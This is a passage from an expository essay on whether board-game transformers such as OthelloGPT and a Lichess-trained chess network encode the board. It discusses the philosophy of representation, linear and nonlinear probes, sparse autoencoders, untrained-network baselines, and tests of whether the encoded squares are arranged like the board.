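An arrangement could, however, help a network learn without helping it afterwards. When two squares have overlapping vectors, a weight change for one also affects the other, which speeds up learning if both need the same change. Facchin's *Neural Representations Unobserved* describes a similar finding by Hartmann and colleagues, who connected infrared sensors to the part of rats' brains that processes touch. The connections matched the brain's map of the body in some rats but not in others. All the rats learned to use the sensors well, but those with matching connections learned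 faster. Facchin doubts that an effect confined to learning shows that the map guides behaviour. On a theory that derives functions from learning, though, such an effect could be enough to give the arrangement a function.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept an odd consequence of this theory. If a network's random starting weights happened to match those of a trained network, it would behave identically but represent nothing, because no training had selected its states. Inspecting a finished network therefore can't show whether it represents the board. Researchers would have to save copies of the network during training and check whether the board-like arrangement appears before or while the network's predictions improve.

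### What does the representing

Philosophers call the physical thing that carries a representation its vehicle. The vehicle of a paper map is the marked paper. In a network, the vehicle could be a neuron, an activation vector, a direction or the whole space of possible activation vectors. Single neurons are poor candidates when the code is spread across a group of them.

Facchin argues that an activation space can't be the vehicle of a structural representation in the brain. He uses four conditions from the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski. A single vehicle must be structurally similar to its target, and this similarity must guide the system's actions. The similarity must be able to guide them even when the target isn't affecting the vehicle, as when someone in Buenos Aires uses a map to plan a trip to Tokyo. Finally, the system must be able to detect its errors.

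Facchin argues that activation spaces fail the first condition because their points are alternative responses of the same brain region. The parts of an object have to exist at the same time, but a region can't be in two states at once, so its possible responses can't be parts of a single vehicle. Shea avoids the problem by allowing a structural representation to be a collection of representations. Facchin replies that a collection of responses is an abstract set, whereas the parts of a mechanism must be concrete. He concedes that a state's place in such a collection might determine what it represents.

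A single activation vector can encode the contents of all 64 squares at once, with a component along the relevant direction for each one. Facchin might object that these components aren't proper parts, because the same neurons contribute to many of them. He makes a similar complaint about cortical neurons that respond to several things and about connections that store several contents. But each component is a weighted sum of physical quantities, much like a centre of mass. Later weights respond to it, and experimenters can change it without changing the components along other directions, so it seems concrete enough to be part of a mechanism.

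The reply doesn't extend to board geometry. An activation vector is a single sum, and nobody can recover from it the angle between the directions for a1 and b1. That angle depends on how the network would encode different positions. The network's weights, however, all exist at once, including the starting vector for each move token and the weights that write and read each square's direction. If anything in the network is a lasting map of the board, it is probably these weights, while the changing activation vector records what is on the board. Facchin's argument against connections still applies if he insists that each connection must stand for a single thing, but whole vectors of weights are better candidates for representations than individual connections.

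Artiga doubts that correspondence with the world is what makes rat maps such convincing representations, because even a simple detector depends on some correspondence between its states and the world. The maps may be convincing because rats use them to plan routes before running them. He also doubts that the features in the stricter definitions usually occur together. If he is right, asking whether a network "really" represents the board is less useful than asking which conditions the network meets.

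### A checklist for board-game networks

Four conditions remain from these accounts. Each needs different evidence depending on whether the claim concerns the contents of squares or the relations between them:

| Condition | Evidence for the contents of squares | Evidence for the relations between squares |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | A probe recovers the contents in new games, and does much worse on an untrained network | A relation chosen in advance, such as a shared row, fits the square codes better than it fits shuffled labels |
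| Exploitation | Changing the encoded content of one square changes the moves that depend on it | Disrupting the relation changes the predicted moves, even though each square stays readable |
| Contribution to success | Making the encoded contents less accurate leads to more illegal predictions | Tightening the match with the board helps more than tightening the match with move statistics |
| Possibility of error | When the network predicts an illegal move, the encoded board often contains a mistake that would make it legal | A misplaced square leads to errors on the lines through it, and the arrangement develops as predictions improve |

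A network could meet every condition in the middle column and none in the last. The hardest thing to show is that the network exploits the relations. Moving the vector for one square closer to another's also changes what later layers read from it, so predictions might get worse only because those layers misread the square. To rule this out, experimenters would have to adjust the later layers' weights so that those layers still read each square correctly, then check whether the predictions recover.

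## Reading the board out of the network's activity

Researchers find out what a network encodes by training a probe, a small separate model that predicts a fact from the network's activation vectors. The network's own weights stay fixed.

### Training and testing a probe

To probe OthelloGPT, researchers run it on a list of moves, record the activation vector at the latest move, and work out the true position with an ordinary Othello program. Each recorded vector then comes with 64 correct answers, one per square. A linear probe for one square has the form

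p(x) = softmax(Wx)

Here x is the activation vector, with 512 entries, and W holds three rows of 512 weights. Each row is a direction for one possible state of the square, so there are 64 × 3 = 192 directions for all 64 squares. Multiplying W by x gives three scores. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Scores of 2, 0 and −1 become probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%.

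Training adjusts the weights to make the correct content more probable. The usual test measures how often the most probable content is correct in new positions. Li and colleagues randomly assigned four-fifths of their recorded positions to training and one-fifth to testing, so positions from the same game could appear in both sets. Nanda and colleagues tested on 1,000 separate games, which is stricter because successive positions in a game are nearly identical.

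Adding the same vector to all three rows of W changes all three scores by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The probabilities depend only on the differences between rows, so two directions are enough to specify what a three-way probe reads.

A linear probe only computes weighted sums, and a board position isn't a linear function of the moves that led to it. A more powerful probe could work out the position from a stored list of moves, but a linear one can't. If a linear probe recovers the position, the network must therefore have done the nonlinear computation. Karvonen (2024) makes this argument for chess in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*.

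Even a linear probe may detect something other than its intended target. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example that a probe for politicians may learn to detect people in general unless its training examples include people who aren't politicians. Similarly, an Othello probe can get many squares right just by detecting which ones are occupied.

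### From black and white to mine and yours

Li and colleagues first labelled each square black, white or empty. Their linear probes never got below a 20% error rate, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. They then tried a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer, which had an error rate of 1.7% on the main version of OthelloGPT and 9.4% on the version trained on championship games. They concluded that the network encoded the board, but not in a simple linear form.

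The linear probes were probably doing little more than detecting empty squares. About 53% of the squares in the data were empty. A probe that detected every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right about 76% of the time (53% plus half of the remaining 47%). The best linear probe was right 79.6% of the time.

Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes had done poorly because of how the discs were labelled. When they repeated the earlier test with discs labelled black or white, the probes' accuracy levelled off at 75%. Labelling each disc "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, raised accuracy to 90.9% at the earliest layer they probed and 99.6% near the end of the network. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own copy of the network and found almost the same gap, with at most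 75.8% for black and white labels and 99.5% for "mine" and "yours".

A little algebra shows why the labels make such a difference. Let m be 1 if the disc on c4 belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black if m × t is 1 and white if it is −1. Suppose the network encodes m along a direction d and t along a direction e, so that the relevant part of the activation vector is md + te:

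| | Black's turn | White's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Black disc on c4 | d + e | −d − e |
| White disc on c4 | −d + e | d − e |

The two vectors in each row add up to zero, so any weighted sum has the same average for black discs as for white ones, and no threshold can separate the two rows. For the same reason, a weighted sum over Code B cannot recover the colour of a square. A probe with a hidden layer can, because its neurons can respond to particular combinations of owner and turn. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe could therefore have recovered black and white from a network that linearly encodes "mine" and "yours".

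As Hazineh and colleagues point out, "mine" and "yours" are also the more natural labels for this task. Whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent, so the same rules work for both colours. Nanda and colleagues draw a general lesson about researchers projecting their preconceptions onto a network.

An accuracy of 99.6% per square still leaves about one wrong square in every four boards. Nanda and colleagues found that accuracy drops towards the end of the game. They leave open whether the network no longer needs a complete board by then or fails to compute one.

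They also trained linear probes to detect which discs the latest move had flipped. Few discs flip in any one move, so a probe could achieve high accuracy by always predicting "not flipped". They therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of flipped discs detected). The probes reached an F1 score of 97%, so the network encodes the latest change to the board as well as the board itself.

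### Chess and larger language models

Karvonen trained two networks, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million chess games that people had played on the website Lichess. The networks read the written record of a game one character at a time and predict the next character. This input contains more information about the board than OthelloGPT's does, because chess notation names a square by a column letter and a row number. "e4" and "e5" therefore share a character, whereas OthelloGPT's tokens for neighbouring squares have nothing in common.

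Karvonen trained linear probes for the 13 possible contents of each square, with one set for White's turns and another for Black's. Within each set, "white" always means "mine" or always means "yours", which avoids the problem with the labels. On 10,000 new games, the probes correctly classified 99.6% of squares in the 16-layer network and 99.1% in the 8-layer one. Accuracy peaked at layer 12 in the deeper network and layer 6 in the shallower one, so the deeper network spread the computation over twice as many layers. Probes on the 16-layer network also distinguished weak players from strong ones with 90.5% accuracy.

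The 832 directions of these probes, or 768 without the redundant one for each square, can't all be independent in a residual stream of 512 dimensions. Some must overlap, or the network must leave out combinations that rarely occur. Chess is well suited to this compression because at least half the squares are always empty. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't require a separate dimension for every fact about the board.

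Beckmann and Queloz report that Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the Othello findings to larger and more recent language models, which developed very similar encodings of the board despite their different architectures. This makes it less likely that the encoding is a quirk of one small network. It doesn't by itself show that the models share a geometry, because if two networks each give every square its own independent directions, a linear map can convert one encoding into the other regardless of how those directions are arranged.

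### Features found without labels

A probe finds only what researchers train it to look for. Sparse autoencoders, a form of dictionary learning, work without labels. They approximate each activation vector as

x ≈ f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + b

where the vectors d₁, d₂, … are feature directions, the numbers f₁(x), f₂(x), … show how active each feature is, and b is a fixed vector. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction of x and penalizes the use of many features at once. Researchers then look for features that match something they recognize.

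Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game on activation vectors from the sixth layer of OthelloGPT and of a chess network. They compared the features with a list of facts about pieces on squares, such as "there is a knight on f3". They measured two things:

- **Coverage** takes the F1 score of the single best feature for each fact and averages these scores over all the facts.
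- **Reconstruction** first picks out features that are at least 95% precise for a fact. It then predicts the fact whenever one of those features is active and calculates the F1 score for the whole board, leaving out empty squares.

The best results were:

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse features, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
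| Sparse features, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The features recover most of the board even though nobody specified the board in advance, which makes it harder to dismiss the encoding as an artifact of the probes. The low scores for the untrained network show that the method doesn't produce these features from just any activity. However, the researchers used labels to decide which features counted, and they reported the best of many autoencoders.

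Coverage is much lower than reconstruction because few facts have a single feature that matches them. A feature for a common configuration of pieces can reliably indicate every piece in it but miss the same pieces when the rest of the configuration is absent. Several such features can together recover a fact that none of them covers alone. The autoencoder's board features therefore often differ from the directions a probe is trained to find, each of which corresponds to one square with particular contents.

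Some features respond to relations between pieces. One feature in the chess network activates when a rook threatens a queen, wherever the two pieces stand. To detect this, the network must combine information about lines of movement. It could apply a general rule about lines, or it could use a long list of patterns for particular squares that all feed into one feature. The feature looks the same either way, so finding it doesn't show whether the codes for the squares are arranged like the board.

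### Testing for a second copy

A probe might read one copy of the board while the network's later layers use another. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the network encodes the board more than once. They trained a linear probe for each square on the output of layer 5, using 50,000 games, and the probes scored 99.4% on 10,000 other games. They then removed the part of each activation vector along the square's two independent probe directions and trained a new probe on the remainder. The new probe scored 33%, which they describe as chance, and they conclude that the representation of the board is unique.

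33% is chance level if a square's three possible contents are equally common. But about 53% of squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so always answering "empty" should have scored higher. Singh and colleagues don't explain the difference. Even so, the drop is far too large for there to be a usable second copy that a linear probe could find.

However, the conclusion about uniqueness is too strong. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 both output 1 when c4 is mine and −1 when it is yours. A probe would normally weight them equally, giving the direction (1, 1). Removing that direction from the vector (1, 1) leaves (0, 0), which erases both copies. The test therefore wouldn't reveal two matching copies, even if different parts of the network used them. It also doesn't rule out a nonlinear copy, because the second probe was linear too.

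The test also doesn't show whether the network has a separate map of the squares. Code B, for example, could use other dimensions to mark where the last move was. It could survive the removal without improving the second probe's score, because it wouldn't contain information about who owns the disc on c4.

### What untrained networks allow

Li and colleagues and Karvonen also trained probes on networks with random weights. The best accuracy for each type of probe was:

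| Network and probe | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| OthelloGPT, linear, black/white/empty | 79.6% | 73.3% |
| OthelloGPT, nonlinear, black/white/empty | 98.3% | 74.6% |
| 16-layer chess network, linear, 13 contents | 99.6% | 74.7% |

The untrained scores for Othello are slightly below the 76% that a probe could get by detecting empty squares and guessing the colours of the others. Whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves, as Li and colleagues note, and a random network preserves some information about its input. Nanda and colleagues report a much lower untrained baseline of 34% to 37%, which is less than a probe would score on Li and colleagues' data by always answering "empty". They don't explain this low baseline, so their margin over an untrained network is probably less informative than Li and colleagues'.

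The nonlinear result is the most useful of these comparisons. The probe's hidden layer improved accuracy by almost 19 percentage points on the trained network but by only about 1 point on the untrained one. If the probe had been computing captures from leftover information about the moves, the hidden layer should have produced some of the same gain on the untrained network. Training must have made the colours of the discs far easier to recover.

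Another possible control keeps the trained network but replaces the labels. Researchers could invent an arbitrary rule that assigns a label to each list of moves, then train the same kind of probe to predict those labels. If the probe predicted them as well as it predicts the real board, its accuracy would mostly reflect its own flexibility. Drawing a new random label for every position would be a weaker control, because it would test only whether the probe can memorize, and scoring on new games already guards against that.

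A neuroscience study shows the risk of skipping such baselines. *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, a preprint reviewed by *eLife*, used networks designed to recognize objects in photographs to process what a simulated agent saw as it moved around a virtual room. Many of the networks' units met criteria that neuroscientists use for place cells, border cells (which respond near walls) and head-direction cells (which respond when an animal faces a particular way). A linear decoder could recover the agent's location and heading, even from networks with random weights.

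The researchers then removed the units that looked most like spatial cells and retrained the decoder. Its accuracy barely changed, and removing the same number of units at random had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest weights in the decoder reduced accuracy more. The information was therefore spread across many units, and the units that looked most like spatial cells were not especially important for recovering it.

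One reviewer called this an important null hypothesis but objected that decoding a location from many weakly tuned units is unsurprising and doesn't test spatial cognition. The reviewer said a proper test would have the network navigate, then check whether removing the units harmed its performance. Another reviewer suspected that distinctive features on the walls made the task easy. The researchers replied that they were only proposing an alternative explanation that anyone claiming to find special cells should have to rule out, not a model of the brain.

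The warning may apply more to the arrangement of a board's squares than to their contents. Nearby points in a room give similar views, so a random network can preserve location without computing anything spatial. The arrangement of squares could likewise come from the input. In Othello, who owns a disc depends on a long history of captures, and an untrained network does little to make ownership easier to read out. Evidence for board geometry therefore needs its own comparison with an untrained network, even though the evidence for the contents of squares has already passed one.

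### The by-product objection

Beckmann and Queloz discuss a further objection, that the board in OthelloGPT might be a by-product that researchers can decode but that isn't a representation for the network itself. They illustrate this with a climate model, which may have no variable for a jet stream, a band of fast wind high in the atmosphere. A classifier with the right background knowledge can still find jet streams in the model's state, but few people would say that the model therefore understands them.

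They reply with what they call the argument from linearity. OthelloGPT encodes the board so that a weighted sum of its activations can recover the state of each square, in categories that match the game from a player's point of view. A deep network could have encoded the board nonlinearly, so they take this as evidence that the network has organized the information into an intelligible structure. They also argue from the arrangement of the probe directions and from the effects of editing the encoded board, but these arguments need separate evidence.

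A linear probe only takes weighted sums of the network's activity, so its success is good evidence that the probe isn't computing the board state itself. Its success also shows that the information is readily available to the rest of the network. Neurons and attention heads start by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so a later layer could read what is on square c4 in a single step.

But a by-product can be linear too. The strength of a jet stream over the Atlantic is roughly the average eastward wind in a strip of high-altitude grid cells. A linear probe could recover that average from a climate model, because it is a weighted sum of quantities the model already stores. If the jet stream is a mere by-product in the model, being linearly recoverable does not make it more than that.

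Hazineh and colleagues trained a one-layer network whose predicted moves were legal about 95% of the time. Linear probes recovered the board from it about as accurately as from the first layer of the 8-layer network (around 91%). But when the researchers changed the encoded board, the predictions didn't change to match. This makes sense if the probe reads the output of the only layer, because the network then has only a final weighted sum left to compute. Whether a move is legal depends on the combined contents of several squares, which a weighted sum alone can't check. Edits in the last two layers of the 8-layer network also had no effect, even though probe accuracy was near its peak there.

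Whether an encoding is linear also depends on how researchers describe the encoded facts. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose output is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron encodes distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and Newton's law uses squared distance. Similarly, OthelloGPT's encoding of the board is linear when pieces are labelled "mine" and "yours" but not when they are labelled "black" and "white". This gives some extra support to Beckmann and Queloz's argument, because the labels that work are the ones needed to determine which moves are legal, and that match would be less likely if the encoding were a by-product.

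The argument from linearity makes it plausible that OthelloGPT uses the encoded board, but showing that it does requires interventions. These succeed in the middle layers of the larger network.

### From contents to relations

Even if the network does use the encoded board, the 64 probes don't show whether it encodes the board's geometry. Each probe is trained on a single square, and nothing in its training links c4 to c5. If researchers renamed the 64 squares at random, changed the labels to match and trained the probes again, the overall accuracy would be the same, although squares that used to be neighbours might now have names from opposite corners of the board. The accuracy therefore can't depend on which squares touch.

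Code A, for instance, would allow a perfect score. Training a probe to detect that c4 touches c5 would not help either, because the answer never changes. Researchers have to compare the codes for different squares.

The probes supply 192 directions for such a comparison, but these may differ from the directions in which the network writes the information. In the earlier example of overlapping codes, the network writes a1 along (1, 0) and b1 along (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. To read each square without interference from the other, the probes must use (1, −0.75) for a1 and (0, 1.25) for b1, which have a cosine similarity of −0.6. Two very accurate probes can therefore point away from each other because the network's codes for their squares are similar.

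## Whether the encoded squares are arranged like the board

Researchers have compared the codes for different squares mainly through their probe directions. The earliest evidence is a set of pictures.

### Pictures of the probe directions

Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces points in a space with many dimensions, such as the 512-dimensional probe directions, to a picture in two or three dimensions. It subtracts the average of all the points, then finds the axis along which they spread out most, then the axis at right angles to the first that captures most of the remaining spread, and so on. The usual measure of spread is variance, the average squared distance from the centre. Plotting the points along the first two or three axes keeps as much of the variance as any projection onto that many axes can. A plot that keeps only a small share of the variance may leave out most of the arrangement.

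PCA would produce very different pictures of the codes described earlier. In the bent surface with 14 neurons, one more neuron switches on with each step along a row or column. Its first two axes keep 63% of the variance and show the squares as an 8-by-8 grid in the right order, with the outer rows and columns squeezed together. Code A has 64 orthogonal directions and spreads its variance evenly over 63 axes. Any two of them keep about 3%, so the pair PCA returns is arbitrary and the squares appear jumbled. Code B has 14 equal axes and wouldn't put the columns in order either.

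Li and colleagues drew pictures like this in three dimensions, with one dot per square and lines joining neighbouring squares. The lines formed a recognizable grid for both trained versions of OthelloGPT. But the same method also produced a grid for an untrained network. They call that grid "somewhat jumbled" and describe the match to the board for the trained networks as only "somewhat clearer". An untrained network has learned nothing about Othello, so its grid must come from the moves and the way the probes were trained. They suggest that the shape may reflect correlations between neighbouring squares.

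Their linear probes have a further weakness: they predicted whether each square was black, white or empty, which the network doesn't encode linearly. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that a linear probe given only a record of where discs had been placed, ignoring every flip, classified 76.8% of squares correctly. A linear probe on OthelloGPT's activations classified 74.5% correctly, and combining the two sources gave 76.7%. With the labels "mine" and "yours", the record alone gave 80.8% and the activations 98.6%. The pictures from the linear probes therefore show how the network arranges information that was already in the move list, before any captures are applied.

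Li and colleagues also plotted the weights of their nonlinear probes, which do recover the colours. However, those weights belong to the probe's second layer, so they describe combinations of the probe's own hidden neurons. A grid in these weights could have formed while the probe was training, regardless of how the squares are arranged in OthelloGPT.

Beckmann and Queloz avoided both problems by applying PCA to the "mine", "yours" and "empty" directions that Nanda and colleagues had found. In a two-dimensional plot of layer 7, neighbouring squares appear next to each other, and each row and column forms a roughly straight line. Beckmann and Queloz think this plot matches the board more clearly than the original pictures do.

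### The argument from isomorphism

Beckmann and Queloz use this picture to answer the objection that the encoded board is a mere by-product. They contrast OthelloGPT with an ordinary computer program, which might store square (0,0) at memory address 1000 and its neighbour (0,1) at address 5000. The program would find neighbours with a rule, such as adding 1 to the column number, so the board's layout would be in its rules rather than in how it stores the squares. OthelloGPT could have worked the same way, with randomly scattered directions for the squares and a separate mechanism for tracking which ones touch. Beckmann and Queloz take the grid as preliminary evidence that it doesn't, and call this the argument from isomorphism, meaning a match in structure.

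The contrast with memory addresses is less sharp than it looks. Many programs store a board as a single list in which row r, column c has position 8r + c, so the square below is always 8 places further on. This order matters only if the rest of the program uses it. A program that moves down the board by adding 8 would break if the list were scrambled, but one that looks up neighbours in a table would give the same results once the table was updated. A network's directions could likewise form a grid that the network never uses.

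Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that they did not test whether the network relies on the arrangement, and they conclude only that a match with the board's structure is present in some form. They also mention the grid from the untrained network, and say that a causal test would address the worry that the probing method produced part of the pattern. A picture from an untrained network, made with the same labels and the same kind of probe, would address that worry more directly, because it would show how much of the grid appears without training. A causal test would instead show whether the trained network needs the grid.

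Even if a network has no map of the board, its probe directions may not be randomly scattered. A programmer can assign memory addresses arbitrarily, but probe directions depend on the positions used to train the probe, and in real games the contents of neighbouring squares are related.

### How correlated squares produce a grid

In Othello, a new disc must go next to an opposing one, so the occupied area grows outward from the centre. Captures also turn whole runs of discs the same colour. Knowing what is on a square therefore helps to predict what is on its neighbours, and a probe can use that.

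Suppose a network uses Code A, with orthogonal directions for a1 and b1. Suppose also that "mine" counts as 1 and "yours" as −1, and that the contents of the two squares have a correlation of 0.5. If the activation along each direction gives the content exactly, the best linear probe for each square gives no weight to the other square's direction, so the two probe directions are also orthogonal.

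If each reading also contains random noise with the same variance as the contents, the reading for b1 becomes useful evidence about a1. The probe with the smallest average squared error then weights the readings for a1 and b1 in the ratio 7 to 2 when estimating a1, and 2 to 7 when estimating b1. The directions (7, 2) and (2, 7) have a cosine similarity of 28/53, or about 0.53, although the network's codes for the squares have a similarity of 0. If the noise has only a tenth of that variance, the weights for a1 become 17 to 1 and the similarity falls to about 0.12.

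This would explain why an untrained network yields a rough grid, since its activations give poor readings of each square. The probes that Beckmann and Queloz used are over 99% accurate, so the effect should be much smaller there. But PCA can produce a clear picture from faint similarities. If most of the differences between 64 directions are spread evenly over many axes, even a weak tendency for neighbouring squares to have similar directions will dominate the first few axes. The picture would then look like a board even though those axes explain only a small share of the variance. Researchers therefore have to measure how strong the arrangement is and compare it with what correlations between the squares' contents would produce anyway.

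### Separating squares from contents

Lee and colleagues did this with a new kind of probe based on the tensor product representation. Their probe builds all 192 directions, one for each square and content, from shared parts:

- A **square embedding** r(s) for each of the 64 squares, a list of 52 numbers in the version they analyse most closely.
- A **content vector** f(c) for each of "mine", "yours" and "empty", with two numbers each.
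- A **map** M, a set of weights that turns OthelloGPT's activation vector into a grid of numbers B with 52 rows and 2 columns.

The probe's score for content c on square s is r(s)ᵀ B f(c). The square embeddings r(s) and content vectors f(c) are the same for every position, while B changes with the activations. Training adjusts all three parts together, only to predict the contents of squares. The probe never receives the squares' coordinates or information about which squares are adjacent.

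On layer 7, this probe was 99% accurate, the same as separate linear probes. It needs two numbers for each possible content of a square because, as PCA shows, one axis separates empty squares from occupied ones and another separates "mine" from "yours".

The tensor product probe has 56,582 parameters: 53,248 in the map (52 × 2 × 512), 3,328 in the square embeddings and 6 in the content vectors. The linear probes have 98,304 (192 × 512), so the tensor product probe has about 58% as many. But a third of the linear probes' directions are redundant. Without those, the linear probes would have 65,536 parameters, and the tensor product probe would have only about 14% fewer.

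A small probe might succeed simply because the 192 directions don't fill all the dimensions they could. Lee and colleagues tested this with truncated singular value decomposition, which approximates the directions as closely as possible using weighted sums of a smaller set. With a set of 80, the approximation has about as many adjustable numbers as their probe but is only 85% accurate. Reaching 99% takes a set of 120 and about 1.5 times as many adjustable numbers as their probe. They conclude that their probe captures structure beyond the small number of dimensions.

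The comparison favors the tensor product probe in one respect. That probe was trained to predict the board, while the truncation only approximates the linear probes' weights and may use its limited capacity on differences that don't affect accuracy. A fairer comparison would use a linear probe restricted to 80 dimensions from the start of training. The tensor product probe uses 104 dimensions (52 × 2), which is possible because it describes each square only once, using the same 52 numbers to read both whether the square is occupied and who owns the disc. The comparison supports this sharing.

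### Measuring the match with the board

Researchers can compare the 64 square embeddings without running the network on any game. Lee and colleagues first plotted them with Isomap, a method designed to preserve distances measured in short hops between nearby points. The plot shows a saddle-shaped surface, with the rows in order along one curve and the columns in order along another.

They then tested whether each square's closest embeddings belonged to the squares that touch it on the board. A corner square touches three others, an edge square five, and any other square eight, so they took that many closest embeddings for each square. About 60% were true neighbours, compared with about 11% if the embeddings had no relation to the board. Most of the rest shared a row, column or diagonal with the original square, which only about 29% of non-neighbours do.

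Their other measure covers all 2,016 pairs of squares. They group the pairs by how many rows and columns separate the two squares, and average the cosine similarities within each group. For example, a1 and b3 go into the same group as d4 and e6. The averages are highest for squares that are close together on the same row, column or diagonal.

To put a number on this, Lee and colleagues used each group's average to predict the similarity of every pair in that group. They report the R² of these predictions, the share of the variation in similarity that they account for. An R² of 1 would mean that similarity depends only on the two gaps, and an R² of 0 that the gaps are no help. They compared OthelloGPT with two baselines:

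| Training data for the probe | R² |
|---|---|
| OthelloGPT's activations in real positions | 0.54 |
| Random codes for the same positions | 0.24 |
| Boards with random contents on every square | 0.03 |

The random boards show that the probe's design did not produce the geometry. Lee and colleagues chose the content of each square independently, so the contents of neighbouring squares were unrelated. The score of 0.03 on these boards is what chance would give, because fitting averages for 63 groups to 2,016 unrelated numbers accounts for about 3% of the variation.

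Lee and colleagues used random codes to test the effect of correlated contents. They kept the real positions but discarded OthelloGPT's activations. Instead, they assigned a random 512-number vector to each combination of square and content, and represented each position as the sum of its 64 vectors. Random vectors of this length are nearly orthogonal, so the baseline resembles Code A. Real positions raised the score from 0.03 to 0.24, which confirms that correlated contents produce some geometry on their own, though less than OthelloGPT's activations do. The random codes also led to far more unrelated squares among the closest embeddings. Both baseline probes were 99% accurate on their own kind of data, so poor accuracy can't explain the lower scores.

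This comparison is the best evidence that the activity of a move-sequence model contains a board-like arrangement beyond what the contents of the squares would produce. But the baseline could be stricter, because its vectors contain only the board, while OthelloGPT's activations also contain information about the latest flips and upcoming moves. This extra activity can act as noise to a probe, and in the example with a1 and b1, noise made the probe directions for correlated squares more similar. Researchers could add noise to the random codes until each square was as hard to read as in OthelloGPT. The high accuracy of the probes suggests that the correction would be modest, but it is unclear from the published figures how much of the gap between 0.24 and 0.54 it would close.

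### Which geometry

An R² of 0.54 shows that the similarity between two squares depends on the row and column gaps between them, but not how, so it doesn't identify a particular board geometry. Code B would score a perfect 1, because two squares have a similarity of 1/2 if either gap is zero and 0 otherwise. Yet Code B doesn't represent which columns are next to each other. An arrangement based on the king's distance would also score 1, as would one based only on square colour, since two squares have the same colour exactly when the row gap and the column gap add up to an even number.

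Code B gives diagonal neighbours a similarity of 0, but Lee and colleagues also found that nearby squares on a diagonal have similar embeddings. An arrangement based on colour would give neighbours in the same row dissimilar embeddings, but they found similar ones. The pattern they describe combines closeness with shared lines in all eight directions. Captures depend on these relations, though captures also explain why the contents of such squares are correlated.

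The gaps between squares leave 46% of the variation unexplained. Some of it may come from features of the board that the gaps don't capture. Two neighbouring squares in a corner have the same gaps as two in the middle, but players reach them at different times. The score would also be lower if the embeddings grouped the four corners by their behaviour, since some very distant squares would then have similar embeddings. Splitting the pairs further by each square's distance from the edge would show whether the embeddings follow behaviour in this way.

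The arrangement is unlikely to come from how the move tokens are numbered. *MetaOthello* describes a network trained on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a version called Iago, which has identical rules but assigns the tokens to squares in scrambled order. Before any rotation, the probe directions for the two games were nearly unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.03. After the best possible rotation, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. Rotation preserves angles, so the directions are arranged in nearly the same way relative to one another in both games.

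But this result doesn't show that the encoded squares are arranged like the board. A rotation can turn any set of 64 orthogonal directions into any other, so two copies of Code A would score a perfect 1. Random directions score high for a similar reason, since random vectors in 512 dimensions are nearly orthogonal. The two games also produce the same kinds of positions, so correlations between the contents of squares would shape both sets of probe directions in the same way.

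### Different embeddings with identical readings

Cosine similarities between square embeddings have another problem. Lee and colleagues note that their probe's parts are not unique, because a change to one part can cancel a change to another. Multiply every square embedding by some invertible matrix A, which stretches, skews or rotates them. Then change the map M so that the grid B becomes (Aᵀ)⁻¹B. The score for any square and content is now

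(A r(s))ᵀ (Aᵀ)⁻¹ B f(c) = r(s)ᵀ Aᵀ (Aᵀ)⁻¹ B f(c) = r(s)ᵀ B f(c)

which is the same as before. The probe gives the same answer for every square in every position, but the angles between its embeddings have changed.

Take two squares with embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Tripling the second number in both embeddings has no effect on the scores if the second row of B shrinks to a third. Other changes work the same way:

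| Change to both embeddings | a1 | b1 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 |
| Triple the second number | (1, 0) | (0.6, 2.4) | 0.24 |
| Quarter the second number | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.95 |
| Skew until they are orthogonal | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |

The probe is equally accurate with any of these rows. A square's closest neighbours can also change, so both of Lee and colleagues' measures depend on which of many equally accurate versions of the probe training happened to reach. They used weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, which probably discourages extreme stretching but doesn't make the embeddings correspond to anything in OthelloGPT.

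The baselines partly answer the objection that the training procedure itself favors board-like embeddings, because it should then have favored them for the random codes and random boards as well. The difference between 0.54 and 0.24 must come from something in OthelloGPT's activations or from chance differences between training runs. Repeating the training from many random starting points would show how much the score varies. Even with the baselines, the cosines don't measure the network's own codes, because those codes could be orthogonal and still lead the procedure to different embeddings.

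A better test would use relations that no change of this kind can alter. Because each of the 64 embeddings has only 52 numbers, there are at least 12 independent weighted sums of the embeddings that equal zero. These sums remain zero when all the embeddings are multiplied by A. Code B's constant step from one column to the next is a relation of this type. The neighbour counts and gap scores would not reveal such a step, since an arrangement could score well on both without one.

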